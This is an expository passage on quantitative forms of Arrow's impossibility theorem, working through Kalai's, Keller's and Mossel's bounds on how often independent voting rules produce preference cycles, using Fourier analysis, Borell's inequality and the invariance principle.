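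A simple rule comes close to this. On each pair, let society follow voter 1 unless every other voter disagrees with voter 1. The function is odd, so the rule is balanced. With m other voters, the formula gives

> P(F) = 2⁻ᵐ − 2 × 3⁻ᵐ + 6⁻ᵐ,

and the distance to the dictatorship of voter 1 is 3 × 2⁻ᵐ − 2 × 3⁻ᵐ. With two other voters this rule is majority, and the two expressions give 1/18 and 19/36. With ten others, cycles occur on about 0.094 per cent of profiles, and the rule differs from the dictatorship on about 0.29 per cent. As the number of voters grows, the ratio of distance to paradox probability tends to 3.

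### Symmetric and monotone rules

The same estimates give a lower bound on how often a fair rule produces cycles. Kalai considered neutral rules that are also symmetric in the sense that, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the electorate puts one in the other's place without changing any result. This is weaker than requiring that no rearrangement change a result. For example, a two-stage election in which equal-sized states each take a majority vote, and a majority of states then decides, meets Kalai's condition even though the result can depend on which voters share a state.

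Under such a rule, every voter has the same level-one coefficient c. The sum of these coefficients, nc, is the average of f(x)(x₁ + … + xₙ), which is at most the average of |x₁ + … + xₙ|. Majority attains this maximum, so it has the largest level-one weight of any symmetric function, and that weight tends to 2/π. The bound P(F) ≥ (2/9)(1 − W) then gives a lower bound on P(F) that tends to (2/9)(1 − 2/π), or about 0.0808. So as the electorate grows, the probability of a transitive outcome under any rule of this kind is at most Kalai's figure of 0.9192 in the limit. Small electorates can exceed this figure, since majority of three gives a transitive outcome on 17/18 of profiles, or about 94.4 per cent.

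Majority reaches only 0.9123 in the limit, and Kalai's argument leaves open whether some other symmetric rule does better. Keller notes that the later Majority Is Stablest theorem of Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz implies that no neutral and symmetric rule can beat majority by more than an amount that tends to zero as the number of voters grows.

Keller also proved Kalai's conjecture that the outcome is transitive with probability at least 3/4 if the three pair functions are balanced and monotone. A function is monotone if changing a vote from − to + never changes its result from + to −.

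To see why, fix x and draw y by reversing each sign of x with probability 2/3. Changing one sign of x from − to + makes the corresponding sign of y less likely to be +. Since f and g are monotone, this change cannot lower f(x) or raise the average of g(y) given x. By the Fortuin–Kasteleyn–Ginibre inequality, the average product of an increasing and a decreasing function of independent signs is at most the product of their averages. That product is zero here, so E[f(x)g(y)] ≤ 0. The same holds for the other two noise correlations, so P(F) is at most ¼. A rule in which three different voters decide the three pairs attains this bound.

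For balanced rules that need not be monotone, Kalai stated that the outcome is transitive with probability at least 2/3, but Keller found that the sketched proof does not suffice and could prove only 5/8. No known example goes below 2/3. The parity of two votes attains 2/3, as does a rule that copies one voter on two pairs and reverses the same voter on the third. Keller showed that a proof of 2/3 must use the fact that the pair functions take only two values, because three linear functions that have the right weights but take other values make the formula equal exactly 5/8.

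### Where the argument breaks without balance

Kalai's formula holds without balance, but the step from rare cycles to weight on level one requires it. The earlier rule that always puts a on top and ranks b and c by majority shows why. Here f is always 1 and h is always −1, so f̂(∅)ĥ(∅) = −1, and all the other terms of the formula add up to zero. So P(F) = ¼(1 − 1) = 0, although only one of the three functions has any weight on level one, and that function is not a dictator.

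This can happen only if the pair functions are unbalanced in different directions. When the same function decides all three pairs, W₀ has the coefficient +¾, so any imbalance makes cycles more likely, and the bound 1 − W ≤ (9/2)P(F) still holds.

Cauchy–Schwarz gives a lower bound on P(F) for unbalanced rules, but the bound can be negative. Kalai gave the example of three functions that return + with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 1. The level-zero terms reduce the 1 in the formula to 0.16, and by Cauchy–Schwarz, the remaining terms subtract at most 0.213. The resulting bound is about −0.013, which leaves open whether the rule ever cycles. The bound is also negative when the last probability is 0.99, so the example does not depend on having a constant function.

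Kalai suggested using the hypercontractive inequality, which gives a stronger bound on the low-level weight of a very unbalanced function. Keller showed that this inequality still cannot complete the proof if the argument uses only the sizes of the Fourier coefficients. In Keller's counterexample, f returns + only if every voter prefers a to b, g returns + unless every voter prefers c to b, and h is majority. The level-zero part of the formula is about 2⁻ⁿ. If we count every other term as negative, the level-one terms for f and h alone subtract about 0.13√n × 2⁻ⁿ, which exceeds 2⁻ⁿ for large n. The probability of a cycle is never negative, so positive terms at higher levels must make up the difference, and a proof has to keep track of the signs.

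Some unbalanced rules have an easier proof. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that f, g and h return +. By inclusion and exclusion,

> P(F) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) + Pr[f = g = +] + Pr[g = h = +] + Pr[h = f = +].

If none of the functions is constant, the last three probabilities are all positive, because a voter can hold any combination of preferences on two of the pairs. As Keller observed, Arrow's theorem therefore holds whenever p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1, and exchanging + and − gives the same conclusion when the sum is at least 2. This argument does not cover sums between 1 and 2, and Keller's counterexample has a sum of 3/2. Keller also used threshold functions to show that no bound linear in P(F) can hold without balance, so any theorem for all independent rules must have a weaker bound than Kalai's.

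## Two voters who each matter for a different pair

Mossel's proof for unbalanced rules starts from Barberà's lemma instead of Kalai's formula. The lemma guarantees only one cycle when two voters are pivotal for different pairs. To bound P(F), we also need to know how often each voter is pivotal and how often both are pivotal on the same profile.

### Influence

The influence of voter i on a pair function f, written Iᵢ(f), is the probability that voter i is pivotal when the votes are random. Under a dictatorship, the dictator has influence 1 and everyone else has influence 0. For majority rule with an odd number of voters, O'Donnell and Tan give each voter's influence as about √(2/(πn)), or about 8 per cent for 101 voters. If f returns + only when all n voters choose +, each voter has influence 2¹⁻ⁿ.

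Influence measures what a voter could do after seeing everyone else's vote, which can be very different from the voter's average effect. In the 2022 survey, Mossel gives the example of a function that follows the majority of voters 2 to n if x₁ = + and reverses it if x₁ = −. Voter 1 is pivotal on every input and so has influence 1. But if voter 1 knows nothing about the other votes, they cannot make either alternative more likely to win, because the result is + half the time whichever sign they choose. In Fourier terms, the influence of voter i is the total weight of f on the sets that contain i. Voter 1's level-one coefficient is zero, so the level-one coefficients alone do not reveal this voter's influence.

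### Can the two events avoid each other?

Suppose that I₁(f) and I₂(g) are both at least ε. Whether voter 1 is pivotal for f depends only on x, the votes on a against b, and whether voter 2 is pivotal for g depends only on y, the votes on b against c. If x and y were independent, both voters would be pivotal with probability at least ε². But x and y come from the same rankings, and each voter's two signs have correlation −1/3.

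Two voters who each matter for a different pair may seldom matter on the same profile, which could be a serious problem. Suppose voter 1 decides between a and b if the number of other voters who prefer a to b reaches a quota, and otherwise the rule ranks b above a. Similarly, voter 2 decides between b and c if enough of the others prefer b to c, and otherwise the rule ranks c above b. Both quotas are somewhat above half, chosen so that each is reached on 10 per cent of profiles. A voter who prefers a to b has only a 1/3 probability of preferring b to c, so unusually strong support for a over b tends to come with unusually weak support for b over c. Voter 2 therefore does not matter on most of the profiles where voter 1 does.

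If the correlation were −1, everyone who preferred a to b would also prefer c to b. In a large electorate the two quotas could not then both be reached, so the two voters might never matter at the same time. The question is whether a correlation of −1/3 across thousands of voters could have nearly the same effect.

### Borell's inequality

It cannot, because of an inequality that Christer Borell proved in 1982. Mossel, O'Donnell and colleagues, in *Non-interactive correlation distillation, inhomogeneous Markov chains, and the reverse Bonami-Beckner inequality*, turned it into a statement about pairs of sets, and Mossel extended this to negative correlations:

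> Let x and y be uniformly random strings of n signs. Suppose that the sign pairs of different voters are independent and that the correlation between each voter's two signs is at most ρ in absolute value, where ρ < 1. If an event that depends only on x and an event that depends only on y each have probability at least ε, then both occur together with probability at least ε^(2/(1−ρ)).

The bound does not depend on n. When ρ = 0 the exponent is 2, as it should be for independent events. The exponent grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, as it should, because at ρ = 1 the two strings could be identical and two disjoint events would never occur together. For voters' preferences on two pairs, ρ = 1/3 and the exponent is 2/(2/3) = 3. Correlation can therefore reduce the probability that both events occur from ε² to no less than ε³.

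Borell's result is the reverse hypercontractive inequality. The ordinary hypercontractive inequality limits how large the peaks of a function can be after noise has smoothed it. The reverse inequality applies to functions that are never negative, and limits how close to zero they can remain. In the form we need, if u and v are such functions, x and y have correlation ρ ≥ 0, and p = 1 − ρ is positive, then

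> E[u(x)v(y)] ≥ E[u(x)ᵖ]^(1/p) × E[v(y)ᵖ]^(1/p).

Let u be 1 when the first event occurs and 0 otherwise, and define v the same way for the second event. The left side is then the probability that both events occur. Since 0 and 1 do not change when raised to the power p, each factor on the right is at least ε^(1/p), and their product is at least ε^(2/(1−ρ)). If the correlation is −1/3, reversing every sign of y changes it to +1/3, and the second event, rewritten in terms of the reversed signs, keeps the same probability.

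The proof of the inequality shows why the bound does not depend on n. The proof uses elementary methods for a single voter, then adds voters one at a time. Both sides of the inequality multiply in the same way as voters are added, so no loss builds up with n.

### Why noise cannot separate two large sets

For example, the event that m particular voters all prefer a to b has probability 2⁻ᵐ, as does the event that the same voters all prefer b to c. A voter holds both preferences only with the ranking a > b > c, which has probability 1/6, so the two events occur together with probability 6⁻ᵐ. This is lower than the 4⁻ᵐ for independent events but above the bound of 8⁻ᵐ. As m grows, the joint probability shrinks relative to that of independent events, but each event also becomes rarer, which lowers the bound.

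The quotas are a harder case because they depend on the whole electorate and very little on any single voter. As in the calculation for majority rule, we treat the vote margins on the two pairs, divided by √n, as Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation −1/3. Suppose each quota corresponds to a margin of s on this scale. The chance of reaching the first quota is then roughly exp(−s²/2), which we call ε. If the first margin is s, the second is centred on −s/3, with a standard deviation of √(8/9). To reach s, the second margin must be 4s/3 above its centre, or √2 × s standard deviations, which has a chance of roughly exp(−s²), or ε². The probability of reaching both quotas is therefore roughly ε³.

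The correlation pushes the two margins apart, but only by an amount of order √n, which is comparable to their ordinary random variation. Any two sets that each contain a fixed fraction of all inputs lie within a distance of order √n of each other. In a large electorate, if the other voters reach each quota on 10 per cent of profiles, both voters matter on about 0.25 per cent of profiles. The figure would be 1 per cent under independence, and Borell's bound guarantees at least 0.1 per cent.

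Mossel and colleagues used sets of this kind to show that the inequality is nearly tight. For small ε, no bound with a better exponent holds for all events.

### From two pivotal voters to a cycle

Since I₁(f) and I₂(g) are both at least ε, Borell's inequality implies that the probability that voter 1 is pivotal for f and voter 2 is pivotal for g in a random profile is at least ε³.

As printed in 2009, Mossel's lemma about this step states both influences for voter 1. The second should be voter 2's, as it is in the lemma's proof and in the 2022 survey. The printed version is false because if voter 1 is a dictator, both of voter 1's influences are 1 but voter 2 is never pivotal.

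Take a profile on which both voters are pivotal, and keep the rankings of voters 3 to n fixed. What remains is an independent rule for two voters, in which voter 1 is pivotal for one pair and voter 2 for another. Barberà's lemma applies to this small rule, so at least one of the 36 ways to fill in the rankings of voters 1 and 2 produces a cycle. In a random profile those two rankings are independent of all the others, and each of the 36 combinations is equally likely. It follows that

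> P(F) ≥ ε³/36.

This holds whatever the third function h is, and it does not require any of the three functions to be balanced.

The factor of 36 can be reduced to 9. Whether the two voters are pivotal depends on x₂, y₁, and the rankings of voters 3 to n. The recipe in Barberà's lemma does not change x₂ or y₁. Once y₁ is fixed, voter 1 has three possible rankings, one of which is the ranking used in the recipe. The same is true of voter 2 once x₂ is fixed. So when both voters are pivotal, a cycle occurs with probability at least 1/9, and P(F) ≥ ε³/9.

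Majority rule with three voters shows how loose each step is. Every influence is 1/2, so the lower bound on the probability of joint pivotality is 1/8. The actual probability is exactly 1/4, since voter 1 is pivotal for f when x₂ ≠ x₃, voter 2 is pivotal for g when y₁ ≠ y₃, and these two events are independent. Multiplying 1/4 by 1/9 gives 1/36, half the true paradox probability of 1/18. The bound ε³/36 gives only 1/288.

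### Small total influence

So if cycles are rare, two voters cannot each have much influence on a different pair. To turn this into a statement about distance, we also need to know what a pair function looks like when no voter has much influence on it.

The total influence of f is the sum of all n influences. O'Donnell (2021) points out that this is the average number of pivotal voters on a random input. It is 1 for a dictator, about 0.8√n for majority, and n for the parity of all the votes. A small total influence forces f to be nearly constant, because of the Poincaré inequality:

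> 4p(1 − p) ≤ I₁(f) + … + Iₙ(f),

where p is the probability that f returns +.

This follows from the Fourier expansion, but we can also prove it by changing one vote at a time. Let u and v be independent, uniformly random inputs, so that f(u) ≠ f(v) with probability 2p(1 − p). We turn u into v by replacing the votes of voters 1, 2, …, n in order with their votes in v. Every input along the way is uniformly random. Step i flips voter i's vote half the time, so it changes the value of f with probability Iᵢ(f)/2. If f(u) and f(v) differ, at least one step changed the value, so 2p(1 − p) is at most half the total influence.

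If every influence is at most ε/n, the total is at most ε. Whichever of + and − is rarer then has probability at most ε/2, because the other has probability at least one half. So f agrees with a constant on all but a fraction ε/2 of inputs.

The Poincaré inequality is loose for very lopsided functions. O'Donnell also states the sharper bound 2α log₂(1/α) ≤ total influence, where α is the probability of the rarer value. Equality holds for a function that returns + exactly when m particular voters all choose +. If the total influence is 0.01, the Poincaré inequality limits α to about 0.25 per cent, and the sharper bound to about 0.045 per cent. Mossel's argument needs only the Poincaré inequality.

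### A theorem that depends on the number of voters

These two facts are enough for a quantitative Arrow theorem that covers every independent rule on three alternatives, balanced or not:

> Let 0 < ε < 1/324. If F is an independent rule on three alternatives with P(F) < ε³/(36n³), then some G in the always-transitive class satisfies D(F,G) ≤ 10ε.

In the proof, a voter is influential for a pair function if the voter's influence on it is greater than ε/n. The proof has three cases, which follow the exact classification of the rules that never cycle.

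If two different voters are influential for two different functions, then P(F) is at least ε³/(36n³) by the bound above, with ε/n in place of ε. This contradicts the assumption, so this case cannot occur.

**One voter i is the only influential voter for any of the three functions.** For each pair, fix voter i's vote, first as + and then as −, and apply the Poincaré inequality to the remaining votes. Averaged over the two choices, the other voters' total influence is at most ε, so each pair function is within ε/2 of a function of voter i's vote alone. Let G be the rule that uses these three simpler functions. Then D(F,G) ≤ 3ε/2, and P(G) ≤ P(F) + 3ε/2. G depends only on voter i's ranking, so if it ever cycles, it does so with probability at least 1/6. Since P(G) is smaller than that, G never cycles.

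**At least two functions, say f and g, have no influential voter.** Each is within ε/2 of a constant. If the constants have opposite signs, replacing f and g by them and keeping h gives a rule that always ranks the same alternative first, or always ranks it last. This rule never cycles, and its distance from F is at most ε. If both constants have the same sign s, let G be the rule that always returns s, s and −s, which is a fixed ranking. F can differ from G only if f ≠ s, or g ≠ s, or all three functions equal s. The last case is a cycle, so D(F,G) ≤ ε + P(F) < 3ε/2.

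No other case is possible. If at least two functions have influential voters and the first case does not hold, all of those voters must be the same person. ∎

This version of the proof gives a bound of 3ε/2 instead of Mossel's 10ε, and works for ε up to 1/10. Mossel's bound is larger because he uses 2ε for the distance to a constant, where ε/2 is enough, and counts some profiles twice in the last case. For k alternatives, he applies the theorem to every set of three and bounds the distance by 10k²ε.

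The distance is at most about 5n times the cube root of P(F), provided that P(F) is small enough for the theorem to apply. For a hundred voters, a rule that cycles on fewer than about 8 profiles in 10¹⁵ must be within 1 per cent of a rule that never does. This threshold is far larger than the trivial one of 6⁻¹⁰⁰, but it still shrinks as the electorate grows. For example, the theorem does not imply that a family of rules whose paradox probability falls like 1/n² is close to the always-transitive class.

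The factor of n comes from the threshold ε/n. With a fixed threshold, the third case would fail, because many small influences can add up. Under majority rule with 10,001 voters, each voter's influence is only 0.8 per cent, yet the function is perfectly balanced. The two-voter argument also gives a very weak bound for majority rule. With 101 voters, ε³/36 is about 0.0014 per cent, whereas the true paradox probability is nearly 9 per cent. To remove the dependence on n, Mossel therefore needed a different argument for rules under which every voter has little influence.

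## Mossel's theorem for all independent rules

With a cutoff of ε/n, small influences are easy to handle, but the bound then depends on the size of the electorate. Mossel chose a cutoff that depends only on ε and proved a theorem that holds for any number of voters:

> There is a constant C > 0 such that, for every k ≥ 3, every n and every ε > 0, if F is an independent rule on k alternatives with P(F) < exp(−C/ε²¹), then some G in the always-transitive class satisfies D(F,G) < k²ε.

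Mossel's 2022 survey gives a more concrete form of the conclusion for three alternatives. Either all three pair functions are within ε of the same dictator, or two of them are within ε of constants of opposite sign, so that one alternative is nearly always first or nearly always last.

The version that resembles Arrow's original theorem also extends to k alternatives. If F is at distance more than k²ε from every dictator, and for every pair of alternatives it ranks each above the other with probability at least k²ε, then P(F) is at least exp(−C/ε²¹). Mossel points out in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) that earlier quantitative results gave no estimate when one alternative of a pair won with probability below some constant, such as 1/100.

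Most of the proof concerns three alternatives. Call a voter influential for a pair function if the voter's influence on it exceeds a cutoff η, which depends on ε but not on n. Every independent rule then fits at least one of these descriptions:

- Two different voters are influential for two different pair functions.
- No voter is influential for more than one pair function.
- At most one voter is influential for any pair function.

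To see why, suppose some voter i is influential for two pair functions. If another voter j is influential for some pair function, then i is influential for a different one, so the rule fits the first description. If no other voter is influential for any pair function, the rule fits the last.

When two voters are influential for different pairs, the argument from Barberà's lemma and Borell's inequality gives P(F) ≥ η³/36. The other two cases need a new idea, because many small influences can add up, as they do under majority rule.

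### The Gaussian Arrow theorem

Mossel first solves a simpler problem, in which the electorate is divided into m large districts of equal size and the pair functions depend only on the vote margins in each district. Each district has three margins, one for each pair of alternatives. When divided by the square root of the district's size, they behave like three Gaussian variables with variance 1. Any two of them have correlation −1/3, as do any two of a single voter's signs.

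Let X, Y and Z be the strings of m Gaussian variables for a against b, b against c, and c against a. A Gaussian rule consists of three functions f(X), g(Y) and h(Z), each returning + or −. As before, a cycle occurs when all three values are equal.

Gaussian rules have no safe dictators. Suppose that society follows the margins of district 1 on all three pairs. A single voter's three signs can never be equal, but the district's three margins can all be positive or all be negative, which happens with probability 8.8 per cent. The only way left to avoid cycles is to fix one alternative at the top or bottom. The Gaussian Arrow theorem makes this quantitative:

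> Let 0 < ε ≤ 1. Suppose that, for every ordered pair of the three functions, the probability that the first returns + and the second returns − is at most 1 − ε. Then f(X), g(Y) and h(Z) are all equal with probability at least (ε/2)¹⁸.

The proof applies Borell's inequality twice, once to show that two functions agree and once to include the third. The inequality carries over to Gaussian variables because they are limits of vote margins.

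Suppose first that one function is nearly constant, say f returns + with probability above 1 − ε/2. Then g must return + with probability at least ε/2, since otherwise f would return + and g would return − with probability above 1 − ε. The same is true of h. By Borell's inequality with correlation 1/3, g and h both return + with probability at least (ε/2)³.

If no function is nearly constant, each function returns each sign with probability at least ε/2. Each function returns one of the signs at least half the time, and this sign must be the same for two of the three functions. By Borell's inequality, the probability that those two both return it is at least 1/8, which is no less than (ε/2)³. The remaining function returns that sign with probability at least ε/2.

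In both cases, one event concerns two of the functions and another concerns the third, and each has probability at least (ε/2)³. To combine them we need a different correlation, because two margins together predict the third better than either does alone. If the pair is g and h, the relevant quantity in each district is the sum of the margins in Y and Z. Its variance is 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 and its covariance with the margin in X is −2/3, so the correlation is −1/√3, or about −0.58. The difference of the two margins is independent of the margin in X, so it adds no information.

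Borell's exponent for this correlation is 2/(1 − 1/√3), or about 4.7. Mossel rounds it up to 6, and the result is ((ε/2)³)⁶ = (ε/2)¹⁸. ∎

When no function is nearly constant, Mossel's printed proof gives the stronger bound (ε/2)³. That calculation uses the exponent for a correlation of 1/3, which is correct for two single functions but not for a function and a pair of functions. The theorem holds without the stronger bound.

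### The invariance principle

A pair function depends on individual votes, which may not be grouped into districts. To apply the Gaussian theorem, we need to replace the votes with Gaussian variables without changing the noise correlations much.

The central limit theorem does this for sums, since a sum of many small independent terms has nearly a Gaussian distribution whatever the distribution of the terms. The invariance principle extends it to polynomials:

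> Let Q be a low-degree polynomial in n random signs, and suppose Q has variance 1. If every variable has a small influence on Q, then replacing the signs with independent Gaussian variables of mean 0 and variance 1 hardly changes the distribution of Q.

Here the influence of a variable is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain it, which agrees with the earlier definition when Q is a yes/no function. The condition on influences is necessary because, for example, the polynomial Q = x₁ takes only the values 1 and −1, but it has a bell-shaped distribution if x₁ is replaced by a Gaussian variable.

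The proof replaces one variable at a time, as Lindeberg did for the central limit theorem. A random sign and a Gaussian variable have the same mean, variance and third moment, so each replacement changes the average of a smooth function of Q only through a fourth-order term, whose size is roughly the square of that variable's influence. If every influence is at most τ, these squares add up to at most τ times the total influence. A polynomial of degree d and variance 1 has total influence at most d, so the error does not grow with the number of voters.

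The error grows exponentially with the degree. The hypercontractive inequality bounds the fourth moment of a polynomial of degree d by 9ᵈ times the square of its second moment. This factor determines the size of δ in Mossel's theorem.

### Majority Is Stablest

A threshold function returns + when the number of + votes reaches a fixed level. In a large electorate, this amounts to asking whether a Gaussian variable exceeds some level. For a pair function f, let f* be the Gaussian threshold function that returns + with the same probability as f. The Majority Is Stablest theorem says that, among functions without influential voters, threshold functions have the most extreme noise correlations. The version that we need is for a correlation of −1/3 between votes:

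> For every λ > 0 there is a τ > 0, independent of n, such that if no voter has influence above τ on both f and g, then E[f(x)g(y)] ≥ E[f*(X)g*(Y)] − λ.

Here, X and Y are single Gaussian variables with correlation −1/3. For two balanced functions, the right side is majority's limiting value of −0.216, minus λ. A dictator's noise correlation with itself is −1/3, which is lower, so the theorem would be false without the condition on influences.

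The name comes from the case of positive correlations, where the inequality is reversed. If a voting machine misrecords each vote with a small probability, then in a large electorate no balanced function with small influences is noticeably less likely than majority to return a wrong result.

Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved the theorem for functions with small influences in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*. Their proof has three steps:

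1. Smooth the functions. With a small probability γ, replace each vote with a fresh random one, and average f over these replacements. This multiplies each Fourier coefficient at level s by (1 − γ)ˢ, which makes the coefficients at high levels very small. The noise correlation hardly changes, because smoothing has little effect on low levels, and high levels already carry a factor of 3⁻ˢ.
2. Replace the votes with Gaussian variables. The smoothed function, which is an average of values 1 and −1, always lies between them. The Gaussian version can leave this range, but by the invariance principle it rarely does so by much, and we can cut it off at 1 and −1 with little error.
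3. Apply another theorem of Borell, from 1985. For functions of correlated Gaussian variables with values between −1 and 1 and given averages, threshold functions attain the extreme noise correlations.

In *Majority is Stablest* (2012), De, Mossel and Neeman proved the theorem of that name by induction on the number of voters. Their proof avoids Borell's theorem, so this result about discrete votes does not need Gaussian analysis. In *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012), Mossel and Neeman showed that any function with small influences that comes close to the theorem's bound must be close to a weighted majority.

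The quantitative Arrow theorem needs the version stated above, in which a voter may be influential for f if the same voter is not influential for g. Mossel (2009) proved this version in *Gaussian Bounds for Noise Correlation of Functions*. After smoothing, the total influence of f is at most about 1/γ, so the number of influential voters is bounded. The proof averages both functions over the votes of everyone who is influential for either. Each of these voters has almost no influence on one of the functions, so the noise correlation hardly changes. The averaged functions have no influential voters, so the original theorem applies to them. To keep the accumulated error small, "almost no influence" must be defined by a second cutoff, much smaller than the one that defines "influential".

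### No voter is influential for two pairs

Kalai's formula expresses P(F) through three noise correlations, so we can now compare F with a Gaussian rule. Let F* be the rule with the threshold functions f*, g* and h*. If no voter is influential for two pair functions and the cutoff is small enough, each noise correlation of F is at least the corresponding one of F*, minus λ. The formula multiplies the sum of the three by ¼, which gives

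> P(F) ≥ P(F*) − ¾λ.

This works because a single rule, F*, attains all three lower bounds and so minimizes every term of Kalai's formula. The function f* gives the lowest noise correlation with both g* and h*, and g* and h* each do the same with the other two functions.

When F is balanced, F* is majority voting in an infinitely large electorate, so P(F) is at least 8.8 per cent minus ¾λ. Among balanced rules under which every voter has little influence, majority voting asymptotically produces the fewest cycles. Mossel calls this a surprising counterargument to Condorcet, who presented cycles as a problem for majority voting.

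For example, suppose voter 1 alone decides between a and b, while majority vote among a large number of voters decides each of the other two pairs. Voter 1 is influential for only one pair function, so the bound applies. The noise correlation between voter 1's function and each majority function is close to zero, and that between the two majority functions is about −0.216. The probability of a cycle is therefore about ¼(1 − 0.216), or 19.6 per cent, more than twice the probability under majority voting on all three pairs.

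For rules that are not balanced, the Gaussian Arrow theorem gives the lower bound on P(F*). Suppose F is not within 2ε of any rule that always ranks the same alternative first or always ranks it last. Then for any two pair functions, the probability that one returns + and the other returns − is at most 1 − 2ε, because otherwise replacing the two functions with those constants would give such a rule within 2ε of F.

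At least one of the two functions must therefore return the opposite sign with probability ε or more. Its threshold version does so equally often, so F* satisfies the condition of the Gaussian theorem, and P(F*) ≥ (ε/2)¹⁸. Setting λ equal to this bound gives

> P(F) ≥ ¼(ε/2)¹⁸.

So when no voter is influential for two pairs, either F nearly fixes one alternative at the top or bottom, or P(F) is at least a fixed power of ε.

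### One influential voter

Now suppose that only voter 1 may be influential, possibly for all three pairs. This case includes dictatorships and rules that follow voter 1 except on rare profiles.

Fixing voter 1's ranking gives an independent rule for the other n − 1 voters. There are six such rules, one for each ranking. We write f⁺ for f when voter 1 prefers a to b and f⁻ for f when voter 1 prefers b to a, and define g⁺, g⁻, h⁺ and h⁻ in the same way. For example, if voter 1 ranks a > b > c, the remaining rule has the pair functions f⁺, g⁺ and h⁻.

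Any other voter's influence on f is the average of that voter's influences on f⁺ and f⁻, so neither of these can be more than twice the influence on f. If η is at most half the cutoff that Majority Is Stablest requires, the previous argument applies to all six rules.

If at least one of the six rules produces cycles with probability at least ¼(ε/2)¹⁸, then P(F) is at least 1/6 of this bound, because voter 1 has the corresponding ranking with probability 1/6. Otherwise, each rule has two pair functions within 2ε of constants of opposite sign.

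In that case we can construct G by replacing each of the six functions f⁺, f⁻, g⁺, g⁻, h⁺ and h⁻ that is within 2ε of a constant with that constant, and leaving the others unchanged. For small ε, no function is within 2ε of both constants, so the choice of constant is unambiguous. Whatever voter 1's ranking, two of G's pair functions return fixed and opposite signs, so G never cycles. Each pair function has changed on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs, so D(F,G) ≤ 6ε.

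We can also work out what G looks like. Suppose that one of the six functions is still not a constant, say f⁺. Voter 1 prefers a to b in three rankings, and the pair functions that accompany f⁺ in these rankings are

| Voter 1's ranking | b against c | c against a |
|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | g⁺ | h⁻ |
| a > c > b | g⁻ | h⁻ |
| c > a > b | g⁻ | h⁺ |

The two functions in each row must be constants of opposite sign. The first two rows give g⁺ = g⁻, and the last two give h⁻ = h⁺. So g is a constant, h is the opposite constant, and c is always first or always last. If all six functions are constants, the outcome depends only on voter 1. G is then a dictatorship of voter 1 or a rule that fixes one alternative at the top or bottom, by the classification for three alternatives.

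### Where the exponential loss enters

Putting the cases together, an independent rule on three alternatives is within 6ε of the always-transitive class unless P(F) is at least the smallest of three bounds:

| Influential voters | Lower bound on P(F) |
|---|---|
| two different voters for two different pairs | η³/36 |
| no voter for more than one pair | ¼(ε/2)¹⁸ |
| at most one voter for any pair | (1/24)(ε/2)¹⁸ |

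The theorem would have a polynomial bound if η were also a power of ε. But η must be small enough for Majority Is Stablest to hold with error λ, which is about ε¹⁸, and the known proofs give this only when η is extremely small.

The reason is the combination of smoothing and the factor that grows exponentially with the degree. To change the noise correlation by no more than λ, the smoothing must be very light, with γ of order λ/log(1/λ). After such light smoothing, the function can still have noticeable weight up to a level d of order

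> log(1/λ)/γ, or log²(1/λ)/λ.

Replacing votes with Gaussian variables in a polynomial of this degree introduces an error with a factor exponential in d. The influences must be exponentially small in d to cancel that factor. So η is about exp(−c log²(1/λ)/λ) for some constant c, and cubing η changes only c.

Mossel takes λ of order ε²⁰ instead of ε¹⁸ because he uses a form of the Gaussian theorem that also covers functions with values between −1 and 1. The exponent in the final bound is 21 to allow for the logarithms. A better Gaussian theorem would lower this exponent, but the bound would remain exponential. Mossel therefore suggests improving the error estimate in the invariance principle, which he writes would have a dramatic effect on δ.

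Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz's original error bound shrinks slowly as the influences get smaller. If every influence is at most τ, the bound is a constant times log log(1/τ)/log(1/τ). With natural logarithms, this ratio is still 0.19 when τ is one in a million, and halving it requires roughly cubing τ.

Mossel gives no value for C. If C were 1, the theorem would require P(F) to be below exp(−10²¹) for ε = 0.1. The trivial requirement that P(F) be below 6⁻ⁿ is less demanding unless there are more than about 5.6 × 10²⁰ voters. The theorem with the factor n⁻³ is also far stronger for any electorate that could exist. The new theorem adds a δ that stays the same as n grows.

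### From three alternatives to k

Suppose F is an independent rule on k alternatives with P(F) < δ, where δ is small enough for the three-alternative theorem to give a distance below ε. Because F is independent, it also defines a rule on any three of the alternatives. A uniformly random ranking of all k alternatives gives a uniformly random ranking of those three, and a cycle among them makes the whole outcome intransitive. The rule on each triple therefore has a paradox probability below δ, so by the theorem it is within ε of a rule that never cycles.

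The remaining step is to combine these approximations into one rule. Each pair of alternatives belongs to k − 2 triples, which might seem to require different changes to the same pair function. Mossel avoids this problem by applying a single criterion to each pair function. If the function is within ε of a constant, or of copying or reversing one voter's preference, he replaces it with that simpler function. Otherwise, he leaves it unchanged.

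Any two different functions of this simple kind disagree on at least half of all inputs. If ε is below ¼, a pair function therefore cannot be within ε of two of them, so its replacement does not depend on the triple.

Let G be the resulting rule. If F's rule on a triple is within ε of a dictatorship, all three pair functions are within ε of the same dictator, and G replaces them with that dictator. If F's rule on the triple is within ε of one that fixes an alternative at the top or bottom, two of the pair functions are within ε of constants of opposite sign. G uses those constants, which rule out a cycle whatever the third function is. Since G is transitive on every triple, it is transitive on all k alternatives.

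The factor k² comes from summing over pairs of alternatives. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and G differs from F on each with probability less than ε. So D(F,G) is less than k(k − 1)ε/2, which Mossel rounds up to k²ε.

This step uses the three-alternative theorem without relying on its proof, so any better δ for three alternatives gives a better one for k. But the step itself probably weakens the bound, because it uses only the fact that cycles are rare on each triple separately, while P(F) bounds the probability that at least one triple has a cycle. Mossel expected that D(F,G) < k²ε could be improved to D(F,G) < ε, and that the true δ is a fixed power of ε.

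## Keller's cubic bound and why it is nearly optimal

Mossel expected the true δ to be a fixed power of ε. Kalai's theorem gives the first power for balanced rules, but for rules in general the power must be higher. Keller showed this with an example before Mossel's proof appeared.

### Cycles much rarer than the distance

Keller's example is the unbalanced rule from the discussion of Kalai's proof. Society ranks a above b, or c above b, only if every voter does, and majority vote decides between a and c. The nearest rule that never cycles keeps the majority vote and always puts b first. The two rules differ with probability 2 × 2⁻ⁿ − 3⁻ⁿ, the same as in the similar example where c was nearly always last.

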